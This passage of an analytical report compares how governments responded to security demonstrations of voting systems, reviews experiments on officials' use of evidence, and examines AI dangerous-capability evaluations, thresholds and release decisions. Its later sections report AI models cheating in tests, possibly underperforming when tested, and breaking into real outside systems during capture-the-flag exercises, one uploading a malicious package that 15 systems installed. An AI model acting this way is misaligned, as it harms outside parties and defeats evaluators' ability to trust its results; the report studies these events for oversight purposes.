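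The demonstration had its main effect through two independent commissions that the minister set up in response. The first criticised the government in April 2007 for knowing too little about the machines and ignoring earlier warnings. In September, the second recommended that every vote should exist on paper. In October the government withdrew the regulation that allowed the machines. Officials then considered having machines print the ballots, but a prototype with enough shielding to block the radio signals weighed almost 100 kilograms. The country returned to hand-counted paper ballots in 2008.

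Jacobs and Pieters credit the pressure group with an extraordinarily effective campaign. Jacobs sat on the second commission, so this is partly a participant's view, but the order of events supports it. Dutch officials had seen no problem with their Nedap machines even after Ireland judged its own unfit for use. The law also helped the campaigners because it required a secret ballot, so evidence that outsiders could read votes obliged the minister to act. The rules for approving machines, however, didn't require any way to recount votes. The Dutch voted on paper again in the general election of October 2025.

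### How Switzerland suspended its system and brought it back

Swiss Post had been running an online voting system in four cantons and wanted to introduce a more secure version. In early 2019 it published the new version's source code and, as the federal government required, invited the public to attack it for four weeks. More than 3,000 people registered. They reported some minor faults, but nobody broke into the electronic ballot box.

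Researchers found the serious flaw by reading the code. The system shuffled the encrypted votes to hide who had cast them, then produced a mathematical proof that it had not changed any. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed that whoever controlled the shuffling could change votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Other researchers found the same flaw independently.

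Swiss Post replied that an attacker would need control of its servers and help from insiders. This was true, but the proof was supposed to protect voters against such insiders. Swiss Post also acknowledged that someone had found the error in 2017 and that Scytl, the Spanish company that wrote the software, had not fully corrected it, so private reviews had not been enough.

The first flaw affected only the new version, which no canton had used yet. Later that March the same researchers found another flaw that also affected the version already in use. Swiss Post said that altered votes would have shown up as invalid during the count, and that this had never happened. It still withdrew the system before the national votes in May. In June the federal government also shelved its plan to make online voting a permanent option.

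The suspension lasted four years. Swiss Post bought the rights to the software, revised it and kept the code open to outside researchers. Three cantons resumed trials in June 2023. Federal rules limited online voting to 30% of a canton's electorate and 10% of the national electorate. Four cantons offered it in 2025. The suspension gave the engineers time to fix specific faults, which critics of SERVE thought impossible for that system. Voters can check a Swiss vote against codes they receive by post, so they do not have to trust their own computers completely.

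### Why India and Estonia kept their systems

Indian voters press a button on a simple machine with no network connection. In April 2010 the engineer Hari Prasad, with Halderman, Gonggrijp and others, published a study of one such machine. They showed that someone with brief access could change the stored votes before the count or install a part that displayed false totals.

The Election Commission of India answered that its procedures would prevent this. It sealed and guarded the machines, let the parties' agents watch them and assigned them to polling stations partly at random. The researchers did not have to get past any of these safeguards, because an anonymous source had given them their machine. The country had more than one million machines, and an attacker would have to reach a great many of them to swing a national election. The researchers thought that the seals were weak and that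 dishonest insiders could get round the procedures, but they had not shown how often that could happen in a real election.

That August, police arrested Prasad over the alleged theft of the machine and pressed him to name his source. A court released him on bail about a week later. The arrest did not address the technical findings, and it gave other Indian researchers a reason not to look for flaws.

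Paper ballots were also less attractive in India than in the Netherlands. Gangs in India had sometimes seized polling stations and stuffed the ballot boxes, and the machines slowed this kind of fraud by accepting only a few votes a minute. An official could believe everything in Prasad's study and still think that returning to paper would increase fraud.

The Commission did add a paper record. Opposition parties had been complaining about the machines since the 2009 election, and parties at a meeting in October 2010 broadly supported exploring a paper record. In 2013 the Supreme Court told the Commission to introduce printers in stages, and by the 2019 general election every machine had a printer. The study probably helped, but the parties and the court had more power to insist on the change.

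Officials now compare the paper slips with the electronic count for five randomly chosen machines in each assembly segment, the area that elects one member of a state legislature. If somebody altered a tenth of the machines in a segment, the sample would include an altered one about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). With the same share altered across a parliamentary constituency of seven segments, the chance rises to about 97%. The check therefore protects parliamentary elections much better than state ones. In 2024 the Supreme Court refused to order a return to paper ballots or a full count of the slips, and India still uses the machines.

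Estonia has offered internet voting since 2005. Halderman and several colleagues observed its 2013 local elections, then built a copy of the system in a laboratory and showed how an attacker could change votes on a voter's computer or on the server. They published their main findings in May 2014, days before online voting began for the European Parliament, and urged the government to stop it.

The electoral committee rejected the findings, saying that it already knew about such attacks, that its safeguards made them impractical and that the researchers had not shared the details with officials first. Voters could use a phone to check that the server had received the right vote, and could vote again if they suspected a problem or somebody had put pressure on them. These were real protections, but voters could not use the phone check to confirm that the server later counted their vote correctly.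 The researchers published so close to an election that officials had little time to study the evidence.

About 31% of voters cast their ballots online that month. In 2017 Estonia introduced a system that lets auditors check the count mathematically. This addressed part of the criticism, though election observers had also been asking for better checks. The online share reached 51% in the 2023 parliamentary election, and Estonians voted online again in the local elections of October 2025.

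### Invited and uninvited attacks

| System | Invited outsiders? | Already in use? | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERVE | Yes | No | Post, fax | Cancelled |
| Washington, D.C. | Yes | No | Post, fax, email | Online return dropped |
| Switzerland | Yes | Older version, four cantons | Mostly post | Suspended, then revised |
| Netherlands | No | Yes, most voters | Paper | Withdrawn after a year |
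| India | No | Yes, nationwide | Paper, with a history of fraud | Kept, paper record added |
| Estonia | No | Yes, about a fifth of votes in 2013 | Paper | Kept, new checks added later |

All three authorities that invited outsiders to test their systems then held back, as did one of the three that did not. If invitations made no difference, there would still be a one in five chance that all three invited cases were among the four that held back. Officials who ask for a test are also probably more willing to act on a bad result than officials who refuse one, so the invitation may reflect open-mindedness more than it causes restraint.

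Officials who invite an attack have fewer excuses for dismissing the result. India's officials could say that researchers had worked on a machine outside official custody, and Estonia's could say that researchers had attacked a copy of the system. Washington's board had chosen the server, the software and the dates itself, so it could not claim that the break-in was hypothetical, though it could still complain about the attackers' motives.

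The skill of the researchers cannot explain the different results. Halderman studied the systems in Washington, India and Estonia, and Gonggrijp studied those in the Netherlands and India, so each had one clear success and at least one failure.

The stage of deployment probably mattered more. Nobody had yet voted with SERVE or the Washington website, so officials could cancel them without admitting that past elections had been insecure. In Estonia and India, accepting the findings in full would have raised doubts about governments already in office. New South Wales, in Australia, faced an even harder choice in 2015, when researchers found a flaw in its online voting system while an election was under way. Officials repaired the flaw and continued the vote. The margin for the last seat in the upper house was 3,177 votes, far smaller than the number of votes cast online before the repair. The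 state stopped using the system only after it broke down during local elections in 2021.

Whether governments withdrew a voting system seems to have depended less on the money already spent than on how far voters relied on it. Ireland spent more than €50 million on Nedap machines, tried them in a few constituencies and eventually sold them for scrap. A ready alternative made withdrawal easier but did not guarantee it. Estonia kept internet voting even though it had ordinary polling stations throughout.

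An authority can also invite a test that is too narrow to find much. In 2017 the Election Commission of India challenged political parties to tamper with its machines but did not let them change any internal parts, arguing that an altered machine would no longer be one of its own. Two parties turned up, and neither attempted an attack. The Commission treated this as evidence that the machines were secure, although its rules had excluded the kind of tampering Prasad's team had demonstrated.

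## Experiments on how officials respond to evidence

Authorities that invited an attack on their voting systems decided against deploying them more often than those that did not, but this may be partly because open-minded officials are more likely to invite one. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because researchers draw lots to decide which officials receive the evidence, so those who receive it and those who do not should otherwise differ only by chance. The officials who did not receive it show what the others would have done without it, which no case history can do. The experiments so far mostly concern policies such as tax letters and school meals.

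### Telling mayors about research

In late 2016, newly elected Brazilian mayors gathered in Brasília for a training convention. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, randomly invited 881 of them to an extra session and left 937 uninvited. In the 45-minute session, a presenter explained that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, gave results from several trials and took questions. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such letters.

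About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group adopted the policy. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly zero to 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so an invitation raised adoption by about 4 points (0.38 × 10.3).

The letters were cheap, easy to send and likely to bring in revenue, so mayors had good reasons to adopt this policy. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that some mayors may only have learned that such letters existed, and that a bare recommendation might have worked as well. But the research findings did affect what officials believed. More than a year later, the mayors who had attended and their tax officials gave estimates of the letters' effect that were about 20% closer to the figure in the briefing.

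### Which tested changes cities kept

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines whether US cities acted on tests they had run themselves, the kind of evidence officials might be expected to act on most readily. Between 2015 and 2019, the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public services, helped 30 cities run 73 randomised trials of new wording or designs for letters, emails and other messages to residents. The researchers asked every city department involved whether it had used the new version after the trial. Because they followed up all 73 trials, their sample does not over-represent successes.

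The cities adopted 20 of the 73 changes, or 27%:

| Group of trials | Trials | Adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative result | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Positive result, not statistically significant | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant result | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| City already sent a similar message | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| Message was new | 52 | 6 | 12% |

A good trial result made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 38% of the changes in the third of trials with the largest effects and 17% in the third with the smallest, but that gap could be due to chance. Adoption rates differed by 55 percentage points depending on whether the city already sent a similar message. Academics and behavioural specialists who predicted the results had expected a difference of 11 points.

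DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. When a city already sends a letter, sending it is part of somebody's job, and changing the wording takes little effort. A new letter needs staff time and a decision to keep going after the trial ends. The cities that dropped new messages generally sent nothing afterwards. The gap was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and also appeared between trials within the same city. But the trials randomised residents rather than officials, so the new messages may have differed from the old ones in ways nobody measured.

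Forgetting does not seem to have been the main obstacle to adoption. Years later, staff recalled the result correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where they said they remembered it. When the researchers asked staff who had not adopted a successful change what would have helped, they named priority from decision-makers as a key factor and ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. Peurifoy had the same difficulty with the SRAM-A. Thousands of people had seen Sandia's burned circuit boards before a cabinet secretary treated the missile as urgent.

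### Why survey answers look different

A newer experiment seems to contradict the record of what cities did. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos showed 1,713 US local officials pairs of invented programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout (*What policymakers want*, 2026). Each description covered 15 randomly varied features, including the size of the effect, the research method and the political situation. Officials said which programme, if any, they would recommend.

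| Difference between programmes | Change in chance of recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 points |
| Fits existing processes | +5.4 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | +2.2 points (not significant) |

In this survey the size of the effect influenced officials most, and political support and a fit with existing processes mattered much less. The most likely explanation for the conflict with the cities' behaviour is that recommending an imaginary programme takes no staff or money, so officials could choose the one with the best result. The effects in the real trials were also mostly small, averaging 1.9 percentage points, which gave cities less reason to distinguish between them. The cities' behaviour is better evidence about what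 happens after a briefing, partly because the survey had a response rate of only 0.7% and elected officials made up just 2.5% of its sample.

Spohn and colleagues found a halo effect in which officials rated a study as more rigorous when it reported a large effect, even though its method was no better. Officials could therefore trust a demonstration with a dramatic result more than its method justifies.

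### Good news, bad news and uncertainty

Officials may also react differently to welcome and unwelcome results. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, many of them mid-level staff, and the rest were aid professionals and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw hypothetical study results, and then gave new probabilities. A random draw determined whether the results included one well above or one well below what the participant had expected.

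Good news roughly doubled the odds that participants would move their estimates more than halfway towards the new figures. Participants also tended to pay too little attention to margins of error, although that finding was weaker and often not statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville simulated the effect of both biases over six studies. A typical participant would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for an unbiased reasoner, and would think the true figure lay within a range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The three professional groups did not differ significantly in either bias.

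Participants did respond to uncertainty when real money was involved. In another part of the study, 308 people divided a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide margins of error for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less of the fund to transfers and 5.7 points more to research.

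The finding about good news is not settled. In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, Hjort and colleagues found no sign that the officials gave good news about preschool programmes more weight than bad, but the test was imprecise, particularly for the larger studies. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates. The experiment more clearly supports the finding about uncertainty. Under simple assumptions, the weight people give a study relative to their earlier belief should grow in proportion to its sample size. One study was nearly 11 times as large as another, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times the relative weight.

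Presenting evidence differently can reduce some of these errors. Vivalt and Coville found that people took more account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent margins of error. Toma and Bell (2022) tested two other aids in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*. *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, a summary of the experiment by the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, lists the participants as 192 federal employees from 22 agencies. They read about hypothetical programmes that varied in how many people they reached and how long the benefits lasted, then stated the most they would pay for each.

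Their valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, meaning that a programme with 1% more impact was worth only about 0.33% more to them. For larger differences, the rule is:

value ratio = (impact ratio)^elasticity

Officials therefore valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much (10^0.33 ≈ 2.1). Showing them two programmes side by side raised the elasticity to 0.59, so they valued ten times the impact almost four times as much. A calculator that gave the yearly cost per person raised it to 0.53. The calculator only did arithmetic on figures officials already had, so part of the low elasticity must have come from the difficulty of the sums, though officials may also have had good reasons not to value impact in exact proportion.

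### Briefings and demonstrations about AI

A search in December 2026 found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned legislators or officials to an AI demonstration or briefing. Such an experiment is feasible, since Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. The closest AI study is an earlier email experiment by Schiff and Schiff (2024), *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, which reports that stories about AI engaged US state legislators as much as expert information did. Engaging with an email is much weaker evidence of influence than changing a vote. DellaVigna and colleagues list a 2022 study of AI training for 301 Pakistani deputy ministers, but it measured support for using AI in policy.

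Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that Michael Moore, the security chief at the Arizona secretary of state's office, showed election officials in the state's 15 counties a demonstration by the nonprofit CivAI. Moore said that more people now respond, "Oh wow, I really get it now." The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* describes congressional staff at its own event trying tools that designed viruses and faked voices. These reactions suggest that people found the demonstrations vivid, but neither account measures what officials did afterwards.

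Recent studies of the public suggest that a vivid experience may not change policy views. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers at the University of Michigan had people write stories with an AI about their own lives under different policy futures. One experiment (1,007 people) was about cuts to science funding, and another (894 people) was about cyberattacks on satellites. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the exercise made the risks feel much closer in both experiments, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations. Support for policies to address the risk rose by 0.67 standard deviations in the satellite experiment but by only 0.10 in the science funding experiment, which was not statistically significant.

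*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among attendees of a Harvard event who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. Officials' views can also shift without a briefing. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for regulation rose between surveys in 2022 and 2023, when public concern about AI was also growing. A before-and-after study of a briefing during that period could have overstated the briefing's effect.

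### What carries over to decisions to hold back

The ten-point effect in Brazil is a poor guide to how often a demonstration will stop a deployment. The mayors had a cheap way to raise revenue, and no rival would gain if they adopted it. A president who cancels a weapon gives up something that supporters value and an enemy may acquire. The greater danger could get more of a leader's attention than tax letters get from a mayor, but having more to give up probably makes restraint harder to obtain.

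Experiments on the most senior decision-makers are also impractical because there are too few of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 32% to 42%, researchers would need about 360 officials in each group, even if everyone attended. They can find that many mayors or agency staff, but not defence secretaries. Researchers can therefore test the advisers who prepare a decision more easily than the person who makes it.

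The survey finding that officials care little about research methods probably does not apply to decisions about dangerous capabilities, because nobody taking the survey had a programme to defend. Officials often examined the method closely when evidence threatened something they wanted. General LeMay objected to the assumptions of the SIGMA wargames, and India's Election Commission objected that researchers had tested a voting machine outside official custody. Weak methods may give hostile officials an easy reason to reject a result, even if they do little harm with a neutral audience.

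If officials do discount bad news, they could discount it more when they want to deploy a capability, because a demonstration of danger is then unwelcome. In the earlier invented example, a test raised an official's belief in danger from 5% to 14%, and the official held back. If the official had given the test half its weight (a likelihood ratio of √3 instead of 3), that belief would have risen only to about 8%, below the 10% limit. The experiments do not show how much somebody with a career or a budget at stake would discount the evidence.

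Help with arithmetic is more likely to carry over to other decisions, since large numbers are hard to judge in any of them. Norwegian People's Aid gave this kind of help when it compared single-warhead and cluster missiles. A minister who saw only that both had a 10% failure rate might not realise how many more duds the cluster version would leave.

The finding about routines probably carries over best, because inertia can affect expensive policies too. Restraint should therefore be easier when a bad result feeds into a decision that officials already have to make. Washington's elections board, for example, had scheduled its public trial before launch, whereas taking the SRAM-A off alert meant overturning a standing practice. But launch preparations can also become routine, and an agency may continue them unless somebody has the authority and a set occasion to stop them.

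## What an AI dangerous-capability evaluation can establish

The leading AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to try to give each launch a set point at which it could be stopped. Their published policies describe what they will do if a model has such abilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Safeguards limit harm from a deployed capability, for example by filtering a model's answers. As with the FAA's test of sonic booms, the organisation running the test usually wants the product to go ahead.

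### From a feared harm to a decision

An evaluation starts from a feared harm, such as criminals using a model to break into a power company's computers. Testers cannot let a model attack a real power company, so they choose tasks that stand in for the harm. In cybersecurity they often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text, the "flag".

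Next, the testers try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They may give the model software tools, let it reason at length before acting, or let it make many attempts and count only the best. In cybersecurity tests they normally switch off the filters that ordinary users face, because a user might find a way round them. The exercises produce a score, such as the share of flags the model retrieved. People at the company then judge whether the score and other evidence put the model over a threshold at which the company has said it will take certain actions.

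OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model could do | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
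| OpenAI: High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI: Critical | Open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filters, access controls, protection against theft |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need | Similar protections for more uses, advice to policymakers |
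| Anthropic: sabotage by AI systems | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Published assessments of the risk |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replace Anthropic's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, logs of internal AI development, outside review |

Companies have to judge whether a model has reached one of these thresholds, because none is a fixed test score. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and exploit them without human help. OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many". Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed list of tests in October 2024, because such tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Since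 then, its staff have had to base their arguments on all the evidence.

The automated research threshold is especially far from what a test can measure. It requires doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as would otherwise take two. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and the threshold corresponds to an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. A company's pace depends on its staff, computers and luck as well as its models.

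### Why a success counts for more than a failure

If a model breaks into a test machine, it can break into that machine, provided the testers rule out cheating. The *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes many cases of cheating in tests of OpenAI's GPT-5. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor instructions or a broken tool, or it may succeed only occasionally and have been unlucky.

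Luck is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a model fails all of 30 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing this is (1 − p)^30. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts, which gives 10%. Users can make far more attempts than testers do:

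| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate | Successes at that rate in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

An occasional success matters more if the user can recognise it. A hacker can test a program that exploits a software flaw by running it, so they can make a thousand attempts and keep the one that worked. Somebody following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might need weeks in a laboratory to discover that one answer was wrong, so a 1% success rate would help them much less.

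The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. If a broken tool caused the failures, the testers would learn little more from 3,000 attempts than from 30, just as testing more M85 bomblets on gravel could not have shown how many would fail in Lebanon.

METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", has a similar limitation. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a time horizon of ten hours will probably complete some fifteen-hour tasks, so the time horizon is not an upper limit on the length of task it can complete.

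Developers can deal with this asymmetry by acting before the danger is proven. When OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it tightened security and paused some internal work on the model. A company that waited for proof could act only after the model had succeeded at a dangerous task, and by then its staff might already have been using the model for weeks.

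### Tasks and prompts that miss the danger

A capture-the-flag exercise can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the exercise normally has a solution and nobody is watching the network or shutting off access when something looks suspicious. It can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a real attacker could advise the model whenever it got stuck. Testers can partly address the artificiality of these exercises by using real software. If a model finds a serious flaw that the software's developers had missed, it has done a real task, but this doesn't show whether an attacker would get past the other defences.

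According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning that models do too well for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold, and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

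Anthropic's risk report that month relied partly on weak evidence from a survey of how people used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the model posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field, supported it.

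Better prompts or tools may also reveal an ability after release. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the results were unlikely to greatly understate the model's abilities. Its first policy had included a safety margin for later improvements, intended to trigger a warning while models were still a sixfold increase in scale away from the danger. The company dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because nobody could confidently predict how large it should be.

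Retesting is a more practical response, and Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. But retesting only helps if the developer can still act on a bad result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and keep improving it.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among its limitations, although METR thought GPT-5 was unlikely to have underperformed on purpose.

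### Companies that mark their own tests

Developers choose the tasks, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. They also lose money if a release is late. Checks by outsiders are usually cited as a safeguard, but the terms those outsiders work under vary a great deal.

METR had an unpaid agreement and ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but removed nothing from it.

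METR got much deeper access that autumn, when it studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic was worried about helping other developers, which is a real concern because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research is also useful to them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without being able to check them.

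METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, which is some reason to trust its reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Government testers can find problems too, as when the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, reported an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

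Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block a release. These measures would separate the tester from the decision-maker. Anthropic's own policy does not, since the chief executive and one other officer normally approve its risk reports. Separation would not guarantee good tests. India's Election Commission, for example, invited outsiders to attack its voting machines and then wrote rules that excluded the attack that mattered.

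### Thresholds that companies revise

A company can change its own threshold when a model approaches it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Lewis Strauss had made a similar argument for building the hydrogen bomb. OpenAI has also said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system.

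Companies have good reasons for some revisions, because they wrote the first thresholds before anyone had seen models with the relevant abilities. In 2024 Anthropic decided that early signs of a model being able to copy itself and survive on its own did not justify its stricter protections, and turned that threshold into a prompt for more testing. In July 2026 it specified that the automated research threshold requires overall AI progress to speed up, so the threshold would not apply if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a change corrects a mistake or avoids an inconvenience, but Anthropic publishes each old version and a log of the changes, so critics can see what changed.

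The July revision did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. On 9 November the company published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it disclosed in a securities filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), that the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The decision therefore rested on a forecast, and no test of an existing model could have settled it.

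Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop anything either. Anthropic commits to delaying its models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and it cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also commits to delaying them if every competitor that has or will soon have a comparable model has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. OpenAI left itself even more discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the 2025 version did not yet specify the responses to Critical capabilities, so the company had to work out many of them when Astra arrived.

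### The baseline for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a deployment adds to what is already possible with existing tools. People who agree about a model's abilities can still disagree about its marginal risk, because they compare it with different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody with basic training who uses a new model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous project:

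| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only books and search engines | 1% | 9 points |
| Existing tools, including AI models from 2023 | 2% | 8 points |
| The best rival model available today | 8% | 2 points |

For a company deciding about a single release, the rival model is the natural baseline, because the would-be attacker will use it if the company withholds its own. Withholding the model therefore prevents only two points of risk. A demonstration's counterfactual influence is measured the same way, against what would have happened without it.

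Small increases in risk add up when every company reasons this way. If four releases in a row each add two percentage points to what the best rival offers, the chance rises from 2% to 10%, though each company can truthfully say it added very little. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic measures how much a model helps relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

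Anthropic still allows itself to justify a decision by pointing to rivals. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies heavily on this argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and protections. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must then approve the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the August report's attention to both absolute and marginal risk but found it odd that the company left cyberattacks out of its main categories.

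A comparison with rivals should also count only what an attacker can use. A competitor's model adds little to the baseline if it is just as capable in a laboratory but refuses dangerous requests from the public. A model that anyone can download adds much more, because users can remove its safeguards. A government that can restrict every company at once has less reason than a single company to assume that rivals' models will be available anyway.

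### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when someone tries to make it perform a task. Behaviour tests, often called alignment evaluations by developers, measure what it tends to do when nobody is asking for harm. A model can show dangerous capabilities in the first and still behave well in the second. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, but in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

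Evidence that a malicious user could exploit a model's dangerous ability is a reason to restrict access or filter requests, while evidence that the model tends to misbehave is a reason to retrain, monitor or isolate it, even if every user is trustworthy. In August 2026 OpenAI had both kinds of evidence. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites Astra's possible cyber abilities and a separate incident involving the company Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen OpenAI's monitoring and containment.

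Behaviour is harder to test than capability, because testers have to anticipate the situations a model will meet. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises meant to measure their capabilities rather than their behaviour. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

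Anthropic's behaviour tests before release had not indicated anything this severe, perhaps partly because such behaviour was very rare overall. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and the three incidents it found involved six of those runs, or one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 such runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

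However, the behaviour was common when Anthropic built a replica of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic had never before tested a model on a task that had no permitted solution while also giving it mixed signals about whether the target was real. The company has now added tests of this kind but expects that other gaps remain. It is also unsure how well the replica's results predict behaviour outside a simulation.

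## AI companies that delayed, restricted or cancelled a release

AI companies held models back years before any of them published a capability threshold. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence with several fluent paragraphs. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

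OpenAI had little evidence of danger beyond samples of the model's writing. In August, two researchers at Brown University published a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, so the delay lost much of its purpose three months before it ended. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the episode a publicity stunt. Critics made the same accusation in 2026, when some of the same people were involved. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a policy team under Jack Clark decided to withhold GPT-2, and Dario Amodei led the researchers who had built it. Both later helped to found Anthropic.

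### Safeguards against biological weapons in 2025

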